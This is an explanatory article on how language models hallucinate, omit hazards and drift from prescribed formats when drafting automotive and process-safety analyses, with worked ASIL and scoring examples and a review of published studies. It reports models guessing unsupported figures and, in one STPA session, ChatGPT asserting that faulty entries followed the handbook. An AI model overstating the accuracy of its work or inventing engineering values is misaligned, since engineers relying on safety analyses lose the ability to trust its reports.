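# Hallucination and Format Drift in Language-Model Output for Safety-Critical Engineering, and How Far Few-Shot Output Templates Help

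## Hazard analysis, safety requirements and language models

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Safety standards for cars, railways, civil aircraft and many other products call for it. Engineers usually do it in workshops, filling in tables row by row, and then write requirements that prevent or limit the harm. They have recently begun to give part of this work to large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text by continuing the text they receive. The models produce readable drafts quickly, but some drafts contain plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the system description (hallucination), and some depart from the layout the project prescribes (format drift). A common remedy is the few-shot output template, which consists of the required layout and a few completed examples that the engineer includes in the request.

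Language models are attractive for hazard analysis because a real analysis can be large. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, studied an ordinary car brake system with antilock brakes and stability control for the US road safety regulator. They recorded 171 malfunctions, 159 unsafe commands, 86 failure modes and 722 causal factors, and derived 198 safety requirements for the system and its components.

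### From hazard to requirement

The car industry's standard for this work is ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) sets out its vocabulary. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as unintended braking. A hazardous event is a hazard in a particular driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark, a failure that would hardly matter at noon.

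Engineers rate each hazardous event, and the rating determines its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the later work must be. For each event they write a safety goal, normally to prevent the malfunction or reduce its effects. For each goal they write functional safety requirements, such as detecting the fault, warning the driver, duplicating a sensor or switching to a safe state. Each requirement, along with the hardware and software that implement it, takes the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. A mistake in the initial hazard table therefore carries through to the safety goals, requirements, hardware and software.

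"Hazard" has a wider meaning in some other methods. In the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and a loss can be an injury, damaged property or a failed mission. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) wrote "dangerous event" instead of "hazard" when they described a water heater to ChatGPT, in case the model had learned other definitions of "hazard" from its training data.

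### Four methods of analysis

**Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA)** is the early step in ISO 26262 that lists hazardous events and rates them for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Engineers take each hazard through a range of driving situations; Becker and colleagues built 201 of these from speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 HARA cases from industrial car projects. Their rows also name the persons at risk, the safety goal and the time within which the car must deal with the fault. A shorter row, from the brake study, looks like this:

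| Hazard | Driving situation | Possible crash | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car does not respond to braking | Hard braking at 40–100 km/h, heavy traffic, moderate bends | Collision with a vehicle or fixed object | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** applies guide words to each part of a system. The method comes from the chemical industry, where the company ICI laid its basis in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand, in *HAZOP*. A team picks a point in the plant, such as a pump or a pipe, and combines words like "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities like flow and temperature. "No" and "flow" make "no flow", and the team then looks for causes (a blockage, a burst pipe, a wrongly fitted valve), consequences and safeguards. Becker and colleagues applied seven guide words to 23 functions of the brake system. One of the guide words was "locked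 function", for a function that stays on:

| Function | Guide word | Malfunction | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control brake fluid pressure to stop wheels locking | Locked function | Pressure remains after the request to brake has ended | Unintended deceleration; unintended sideways motion |

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** treats a system as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the loops, look for unsafe control actions and then work out how each could come about. An unsafe control action is a command that is dangerous in some context when a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong length of time. The *STPA Handbook* insists on the context, since no engineer would design in a command that was always unsafe. It divides each entry into five parts, and an entry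 from the brake study fits them:

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control module | Provided | Increase pressure at all wheels | Neither the driver nor another system is requesting braking | Unintended deceleration |

In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, engineers work upwards from the parts of a system, listing how each component or function can fail, then the effects and causes. A full FMEA also estimates how likely each cause is and how likely the existing checks are to catch it. Becker and colleagues left those estimates out because they had no specific design to take data from.

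| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control module | Commands too much pressure at the rear wheels | Unintended deceleration | Firmware crash after parameters become corrupted | Periodic checks |

Even experts get different lists of hazards from different methods. In the brake study, HAZOP produced nine vehicle-level hazards and STPA thirteen, which the analysts merged into nine. Only HAZOP identified the hazard of a car rolling the wrong way after a fault in the feature that holds it on a hill. Becker and colleagues warn that their list of malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement. An expert's table is a good reference for marking a model's work, but a hazard found only in the model's table may still be real.

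### How S, E and C give the ASIL

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in the driving situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). ISO 26262 turns the three ratings into a level with a fixed table, and Schildbach gives a shortcut for it. When all three ratings are non-zero, add the numbers:

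- S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A
- S + E + C = 8 gives ASIL B
- S + E + C = 9 gives ASIL C
- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D

A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any of the three ratings, gives QM ("quality management"), which means normal engineering practice is enough. The shortcut matches all 36 cells of the official table. Half of those cells are QM, and only one is D.

Take an event rated S3, E4 and C2. The sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the level is ASIL C. Changing one rating at a time gives:

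| Ratings | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|
| S3, E4, C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| S3, E4, C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| S3, E2, C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| S3, E1, C2 | 6 | QM |

The possible injuries are equally bad in every row. A low level can mean that the situation is rare or that drivers can usually cope with it.

A spreadsheet can add up the ratings, but choosing them takes judgement, and experts differ. Becker and colleagues report that two analysts considering unintended acceleration at 100–130 km/h, in heavy traffic on moderate bends, agreed on severity and exposure, but one rated controllability C2 and the other C3. For such cases, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), published by the industry body SAE, offers a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion. According to Schildbach, the target for random hardware failures is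 ten times stricter at ASIL D than at ASIL C, at 10 per billion hours instead of 100. With language models, a convincing description of a hazard can still lead to a wrong controllability rating, as Wu and colleagues point out. The fixed table then turns that rating into a wrong ASIL.

### Requirement templates

A requirement template is a fixed sentence pattern with blanks. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives one pattern for each type of unsafe control action:

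| If the danger comes from | the requirement reads |
|---|---|
| withholding the command | Controller X shall provide command Y when D |
| giving the command | Controller X shall not provide command Y when E |
| bad timing | Controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of G |
| wrong duration | Controller X shall stop providing command Y within H seconds of J |

The STPA row for the brakes becomes "The brake control module shall not increase pressure at all wheels when neither the driver nor another system is requesting braking." The pattern requires the writer to name a controller, a command and a condition, which makes the requirement easier to test, but it cannot supply the facts. Early in a project nobody may know the number of seconds, and both the *STPA Handbook* and the brake study write "TBD" (to be determined) for missing figures. A language model can just as easily fill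 the gap with an invented number.

### Tokens, prompts and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a comma. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the description of the system and any examples. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token according to them, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. This cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

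Temperature is a setting that makes the picking more or less random. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model has rated an event S3 and E4 and has written the letter "C" of the last rating. The next token can be either "2", with a score of 5, or "3", with a score of 4. At temperature 1, the model writes C2 in about 73% of runs and C3 in about 27%, which changes the result from ASIL C to ASIL D. At temperature 0.1, it writes C2 more than 99.99% of the time. Wu and colleagues used 0.1, on models that allow the setting, to reduce variability. But if the correct rating in this example is C3, the low temperature makes the model wrong almost every time.

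### Hallucination, omission and format drift

The simplest water heater that Diemert and Weber described is a small example that can illustrate all three faults. A controller sends an "enable" signal to a heater, which warms the water in a tank for as long as the signal lasts. A thermometer reports the water temperature to the controller. Water enters at between 5 and 60 °C and flows out at the same rate as it flows in. The only hazard, labelled H-1 here, is that the water flowing out is hotter than 90 °C. In this hypothetical case, a project team asks a model to draft requirements and unsafe control actions, with each action set out in the five fields of the STPA table and its type chosen from a fixed list. The three faulty drafts that follow are invented.

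*Hallucination* is output that is plausible but false, or that the system description does not support. For example, a model might write this requirement for a water heater: "The Controller shall stop providing the enable signal within 2 seconds of the pressure relief valve opening." The sentence follows the requirement template and sounds sensible because many real water heaters have such a valve, but this heater's description does not mention one, and nobody specified the 2-second limit.

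Hallucinations can also be plainly false. When Diemert and Weber asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT about a more complex version of the heater, with valves, it answered that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out, although the incoming water cools the tank. The rest of the answer was partly correct and useful, which makes such an error easy to miss.

*Omission* is the absence of a hazard, condition or detail that belongs in the analysis. When asked why the heater might stay on too long, the model lists three reasonable causes: a controller fault that keeps the signal on, a heater that keeps running after the signal stops, and a setpoint entered too high. It leaves out a thermometer that reads too low, which would make a working controller keep heating. A reviewer who checks only the listed causes will find no error.

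*Format drift* occurs when a model departs from the prescribed fields, values, names or sentence pattern, within one output or between runs. For example, in the first row the model gives the type as "applied too long", as instructed, but by the fourth row it writes "excessive duration" and calls the Controller the "control unit". The next run leaves out the hazard field. An engineer will understand all of it, but a script that sorts the rows by type will count one type as two. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that develops a HARA assistant, uses the term in a similar sense. Its *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* argues that free-form answers are hard to trace to their inputs and hard to review systematically, though it gives no measurements.

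### Well formed, consistent and right

Output is well formed if it follows the output template, the fixed layout of fields and allowed values. It is consistent if repeated runs give the same content. It is right if it is true of the actual system and leaves out nothing that matters. These properties come apart easily, as two more invented answers about the water heater show:

| Answer | Well formed? | True? |
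|---|---|---|
| Controller / not provided / enable signal / water is below the setpoint / H-1 | Yes | No |
| "If the controller leaves the heater on once the tank is hot enough, the water coming out could pass 90 °C." | No | Yes |

The row is false because withholding the signal keeps the heater off, and incoming water at 60 °C or less cannot push the tank above 90 °C. But every field holds a permitted value, so an import tool will accept the row. If the next tool applies the requirement template, it will produce "The Controller shall provide the enable signal when the water is below the setpoint" and link it to H-1, which records an instruction to switch the heater on as protection against overheating.

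The sentence describes a real danger, but the import tool will probably reject it because it has no type, separate context or hazard label. An engineer can fix that in a minute by copying the content into the right fields. The false row takes longer to deal with because someone first has to notice it.

Comparing repeated runs does not reliably show whether a row is true. At a low temperature, the model may return the false row in all twenty runs. At a higher one, it may express the true sentence correctly in twenty different ways, and a program that compares the wording will report twenty disagreements. Software can check the fields and compare the runs without any knowledge of water heaters, but to find the false row, a reviewer has to know what happens in the tank when the signal stops.

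## Why language models invent engineering content

### Gaps in the system description

A system description almost never contains everything a hazard analysis needs. A sensor's range or a loaded vehicle's braking distance may still be unknown, or be in a document that nobody attached. An engineer who notices the gap can ask a colleague or write "TBD". A language model instead continues the text, and the most likely continuation of "The sensor detects obstacles up to" is a number. That number reflects similar systems in the training data and may be wrong for this one.

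*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. The text of an ambiguous request supports more than one reading. An underspecified request is clear about the task but lacks a fact needed to complete it. "Check that the warning comes early enough" is ambiguous if the car has two warnings, and underspecified if nobody has stated the braking distance. The wording doesn't show that the distance is missing, so a model can assume a value and answer confidently without mentioning the assumption.

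*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how often models fill such gaps. Each of the 30 test cases combined a three-part question with a short reference text that often covered only one or two of the parts. The subjects were immigration, education and software, but the task resembles drafting from an incomplete specification. When the prompt merely introduced the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short reduced the rates to 0% and 6%, respectively.

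Most remaining errors were statements slightly stronger than their source. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A similar change in a hazard table could turn "drivers can usually steer away" into "drivers can steer away" and support a controllability rating that is too low. The language model Mohammadi used to mark the answers found unsupported additions in 2% and 8% of the covered parts. A stronger model found them in 17% and 19% of the same parts.

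A model may notice that a request is missing information and still not ask for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined research agents, models that search for material and write reports on their own. When the agents recognised that a request was underspecified, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell more in these runs than in runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing. A reviewer can at least check a stated assumption.

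### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why models guess, with one part for each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of labelling a given statement as valid or invalid. They prove that the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate on the labelling task, provided that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data and that false statements far outnumber valid ones. This holds even if the training data contain no errors. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least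 20% of birthdays wrong. The response time of a particular brake valve is similarly hard to infer from patterns, and for a new design it will not be in the training data at all.

Later training can correct many of these errors, but developers compare models on tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this scoring, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

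The version of the argument published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a telling comparison of two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 points |

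Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

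This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

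In the earlier example, a model gives the rating C2 a probability of 73%. If C2 is right 73% of the time, ordinary grading rewards writing C2. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, however, the expected score is 0.73 − 0.27 × 3 = −0.08, so the model should decline to rate the event, which scores 0. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

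Current models only partly follow stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero they would have received for declining every question.

Smaller models did worse in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), whose main test covered twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share of declined questions, but that share fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the option to abstain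 and almost ignored the threshold. Because an output template can also permit "unknown" as a value, Moon's result is a good reason to check which fields a model marks "unknown" as well as how many.

A threshold also fails to catch a wrong answer that the model rates as near certain. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that uncertainty measures miss these errors because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

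There is some evidence that models contain usable signals of when they can't answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models just before they wrote the first token of an answer. They measured the difference between the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and the highest score among tokens that begin an admission such as "Insufficient evidence". This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. Parts of the model that favoured answering acted early, and parts that favoured abstaining acted later and often too weakly. A small add-on program that read the activity of these parts made the decision to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurate.

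That supports the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 argument, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. It does not show that test scores caused the weakness, since Nguyen and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary their training or grading. The incentive argument also fits a single factual question better than a hazard table. In the theory, a long answer is an error if it contains any falsehood, so a table with no false rows counts as valid even if it omits the worst hazard.

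### When training overrides the document

Even with the missing specification attached, the model may still write something that contradicts it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text or instructions. Faithfulness errors can arise because the score of each next token depends on both the prompt and patterns from training, and the model may follow those patterns when they conflict with the prompt.

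A model might be given a clear description of a mining vehicle in which springs apply the brakes and hydraulic pressure releases them. In ordinary cars, pressure applies the brakes, and far more text exists about cars. The model may therefore write that a loss of pressure would leave the vehicle unable to stop, when it would actually make the vehicle brake without warning. A reviewer could easily approve this error because every component mentioned is real and the sentence would be correct for most cars.

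Giving a model a list of valid names can stop it from inventing new ones, but it may still pick the wrong name from the list. Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex for a program that turns off a car's wipers when the hood is open. Given only a one-line request, all three models used vehicle signals that do not exist. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, the models stopped inventing signals but confused similar ones, choosing a signal ending in "Wiping.System.Mode" where the task needed one ending in "Wiping.Mode". This was one task on models that are now old, but the mistake matters for hazard tables because checking that a signal exists would not catch it.

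The supplied document can be wrong, such as when someone attaches last year's specification. Mohammadi cites a 2026 experiment by Setiawan on small models, where telling the models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Telling a model to trust the document above all else prevents errors that come from departing from the document, but makes the model more likely to repeat errors in it.

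### Errors along the chain

Each step of a hazard analysis takes the previous one as given. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that works this way. A model first drafts the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. For every command, the software creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For every unsafe control action found, the software then creates a slot for a safety constraint, a requirement that prevents the action.

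The slots prevent the model from skipping a type of unsafe control action, but they are only as complete as the list of commands. If the model adds a nonexistent relief valve to the water heater and a command to open it, the software will prompt for four unsafe control actions and up to four requirements about that valve. If the model omits the command that changes the temperature setpoint, the software never creates its four slots. The finished table has no blank cells in either case.

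Later steps can also make an early mistake look more credible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, studied agents that turn a written design brief into input for software that computes the shape of a part. An agent might add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes how much material the design may use. The software can still compute a valid answer to the altered problem. Tools for handling geometry raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44 out of 50 briefs, but they also led the agent to deliver more wrong specifications as finished. Those specifications had passed the automatic rules for a well-formed problem.

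Even a low error rate per row adds up. Suppose a table has 20 rows, each row has a 0.95 chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole table is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 64% of such tables would contain at least one error, although on average only one row in twenty is wrong.

Real errors are not independent, because rows share assumptions. In one extreme case, a false assumption spoils all 20 rows in 5% of tables, and every row is right in the rest. Each row still has a 0.95 chance of being right, but now 95% of tables are free of errors. At the opposite extreme, every table has exactly one wrong row, in a random position, so each row again has a 0.95 chance of being right but no table is free of errors. Row accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of whole tables unless someone also measures how the errors cluster. Five rows that agree about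 the relief valve do not confirm one another, because they may all depend on a single invention. A reviewer who finds one wrong row therefore has reason to trace its assumption through the rest.

### Six kinds of content error

Existing classifications tend to follow the cause of an error. *HaVen* (2025), which concerns code for digital circuits, separates misread diagrams and symbols, missing specialist knowledge, and faulty logic such as a mishandled corner case. Those categories help someone who wants to improve the model. A reviewer of a hazard analysis needs to know where to look, so it is more useful to sort errors by the evidence that would expose them. The examples here are invented and use the water heater, except for the rating:

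| Error | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented component or signal | A requirement refers to a pressure relief valve that the heater does not have | The parts list, the control diagram and the definition of each signal |
| Invented or misapplied standard clause | A requirement for the heater cites ISO 26262, which covers cars | The current text of the standard, including its scope |
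| Wrong causal link | "Withholding the enable signal overheats the water" | A trace of the control loop by someone who knows the physics, a simulation or a test |
| Wrong rating | C2 for an event that most drivers could not control | Driver tests for controllability, accident data for severity, traffic data for exposure |
| Untestable requirement | "The Controller shall respond appropriately to high temperatures" | An attempt to write a test with a clear pass and fail |
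| Omission | No row covers a thermometer that reads too low | A separate list of hazards and causes from another team, another method or past incidents |

A wrong citation to a standard can be easy to miss when the conclusion is correct. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that rightly rejects a loan but cites the wrong regulatory clause. A safety requirement can likewise be sensible while its stated justification is false, so the reviewer has to check the standard even when the requirement looks right. Untestable requirements are easier to catch. Tetteh and colleagues quote "the system should be safe" as one that gives a tester nothing to measure. Asking the model for a number may replace a vague requirement with an unfounded one, so someone still has to trace the number to a calculation or a measurement.

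Omissions are the hardest to see because they leave no text to check. A reviewer can compare a doubtful valve with the parts list, but nothing prompts them to look for a thermometer fault that was left out. Software has the same difficulty. Yang and Wang note that their rules cannot tell whether a washer should stay solid in the design if the brief never mentions it. Repeated runs may not help, since a model that favours what is typical can leave out the same unusual hazard each time. A missing row is harder to notice than a field marked "unknown", which at least shows where work remains.

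Someone can find an omission only by checking the model's draft against a list that did not come from it. One expert list may not be enough, since in the brake study STPA missed a hazard that HAZOP found.

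## Errors experts found in generated hazards and requirements

Measuring a model's errors also requires a standard that did not come from the model. Some researchers compare the model's draft with a published expert analysis, and others ask experienced analysts to judge each row. Reported success rates range from 19% to 98%. The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the judges agreed to count as correct.

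### Partly useful answers

Diemert and Weber asked the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of their water heater. Using a fixed question pattern, they asked, for example, whether providing the enable signal too early could make the outflowing water exceed 90 °C. The prompt described the system but contained no completed examples. Both had experience with STPA, and they labelled every word of every answer as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. After they discussed their differences, their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

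Later papers often quote the finding that 64% of the responses (50 of 78) contained useful information, but a response needed only one useful word to count. By the same rule, 59% (46 of 78) contained something incorrect, so at least 18 responses contained both. By word count, about 35% of the text was correct and useful, and roughly a quarter was incorrect.

The share of incorrect words rose with the complexity of the heater, from 11% for the simplest version to 17% with valves and 36% with a second feedback loop. ChatGPT also seemed to use "unlikely" and "no" as synonyms, which matters because a hazard analysis keeps unlikely events in the table but leaves out impossible ones. Diemert and Weber still found the answers helpful for brainstorming because working out why an explanation was wrong sometimes led them to a new idea, though this requires a reader who can tell that the explanation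 is wrong.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's output with published expert analyses of two systems, an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. Two independent teams of experts checked the results. For the command to brake, the published analysis lists four unsafe control actions. When the researchers asked for the whole STPA in one request, ChatGPT missed two: braking when there is no risk of a collision, and braking for too long or too short a time. When they asked for one step at a time, it found everything in the expert lists and more. It did best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question.

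Even the two unsafe control actions that ChatGPT found in one request depended on generous marking. Qi and colleagues matched the experts' "no brake command" with ChatGPT's "Failure of the sensor to detect an obstacle". A sensor fault can cause a missing brake command, but STPA identifies such causes in a later step.

### Component faults in place of hazards

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, applied the method's definitions much more strictly. The paper reports a session in which the newest ChatGPT was given the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The prompts were simple, like those others had proposed for this work. Thomas rejected the entire first list of hazards because it named component faults, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, instead of states of the whole system, such as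 a satellite in an unstable orbit.

The next prompt instructed ChatGPT to follow the handbook's sentence structure and to treat the satellite as the system. ChatGPT produced entries such as a satellite's "onboard processing unit" failing to carry out commands. The entries now had the word "satellite" in the right place but still described broken components. The answer nevertheless stated that the entries followed the STPA guideline.

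After 22 prompts and two hours, the session had produced two hazards. Thomas's reference list, from earlier work by human analysts, has three. Thomas estimates that people new to STPA need 20 to 30 minutes of learning, then 10 to 20 minutes and one to three rounds of review for the same part of the analysis. ChatGPT tended to change only the words mentioned in a correction, so related mistakes remained until a later prompt pointed them out. It also stopped following handbook rules that it had applied earlier in the chat.

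This was one session on one system, with no attempt to find a better prompt, and the times given for people are estimates of typical practice. It is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails at STPA, but better evidence that a fluent list can completely fail to meet the method's definitions. Thomas adds that most of the wrong results would probably look reasonable to someone without STPA training.

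Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) also tested GPT-4 on STPA. According to Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, about half of the unsafe control actions it generated needed expert correction. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, likewise put the correct share at about half, and they point out that each prompt supplied only one control action, which kept the model from analyzing the system as a whole. A correction can mean anything from changing a hazard label to deleting an invented danger, so the share needing correction is a poor measure of how serious the errors were.

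*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found that language models had difficulty analysing a system as a whole. ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) without human help. FRAM examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format, but neither model applied systems thinking, which means analysing how the parts affect one another, and neither followed up on its own earlier output.

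If a model starts afresh at each step of an STPA, the tables may each look sensible while the links between them are wrong or missing.

### Similar wording, invalid scenarios

The clearest example of a draft that looks good but has poor content comes from process safety. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. Each model produced worksheets that ran to dozens of pages. The researchers compared these with a worksheet that experts had prepared, and separately assessed whether the scenarios were valid.

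All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet. Only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning valid in content and not just in wording. (Siddique attributes this result to Qi and colleagues, but the journal record names Junseo Lee, Sunhwa Park, Sehyeon Oh and Byungchol Ma.)

The similarity measure was an F1 score, which combines two proportions. In its simplest form for text, precision *P* is the share of the generated words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference words that occur in the generated text. Then

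F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Other versions compare numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words. An invented example with exact words is enough to show how similarity and validity can separate. Suppose the expert has written "Cooling water valve fails closed, so flow stops and reactor temperature rises", and two models offer these alternatives:

| Generated scenario | Words shared with the expert's 12 | F1 | Valid? |
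|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water valve fails open, so flow stops and reactor temperature rises | 11 | 0.92 | No |
| Loss of coolant supply causes overheating because the inlet valve sticks shut | 1 | 0.08 | Yes |

The first scenario has the cause backwards, since a valve stuck open does not stop the flow. The second describes the expert's scenario in different words. A measure that compares meanings would give the second a much better score, but it might still give the first a high score because "open" and "closed" appear in very similar sentences.

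Scoring a whole worksheet at once can hide more errors. Suppose the expert attributes "no flow" to a stopped pump and "more flow" to a valve stuck open, and the model swaps the two causes. Every word still matches, so the F1 score is 1.0, although both scenarios are wrong. HAZOP worksheets also repeat the same guide words, quantities and equipment names, so a model can match these by copying them from the prompt and the diagram without working out what would happen in the plant.

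Validity is harder to achieve because a scenario is a chain of claims. The cause must be able to produce the deviation, the deviation must be able to lead to the consequence, and the consequence must be possible in this particular plant. If each claim is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the share of scenarios with all three right is

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

A model that is right about most individual claims can therefore still produce mostly invalid scenarios.

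A similarity score can help find a worksheet that skips half the plant or analyses the wrong equipment. It cannot replace checking the scenarios, and a team that chose a model by similarity alone would be choosing partly for vocabulary. Checking also takes time. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the best validity rate in the study, about 13 of these would be valid, and engineers would have to find and reject more than 20. At the worst rate, fewer than 7 would be valid.

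Lee and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as operating instructions and inspections. Each one may be reasonable, but several can depend on the same operator noticing the same alarm. Three such procedures may therefore offer less protection than a single well-designed automatic shutdown.

*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate prompt, with several steps, written reasoning and few-shot examples, for a portable water production system. Experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Judging these separately is better than using a single similarity figure, which can't distinguish a draft that is accurate in every row but omits half the hazards from one that covers every hazard in rows too vague to use.

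### Satellite faults in a brake analysis

Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported far better results. They describe their test material as real-world STPA models, but the main test used a teaching example from the *STPA Handbook*, the wheel brakes of an aircraft. People had already done the first two steps of the analysis. The prompt gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards, a picture of the control loops and a few examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. A second prompt asked for 50 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Annotators who knew STPA then judged the shuffled output, using almost the same labels as Diemert and Weber:

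| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

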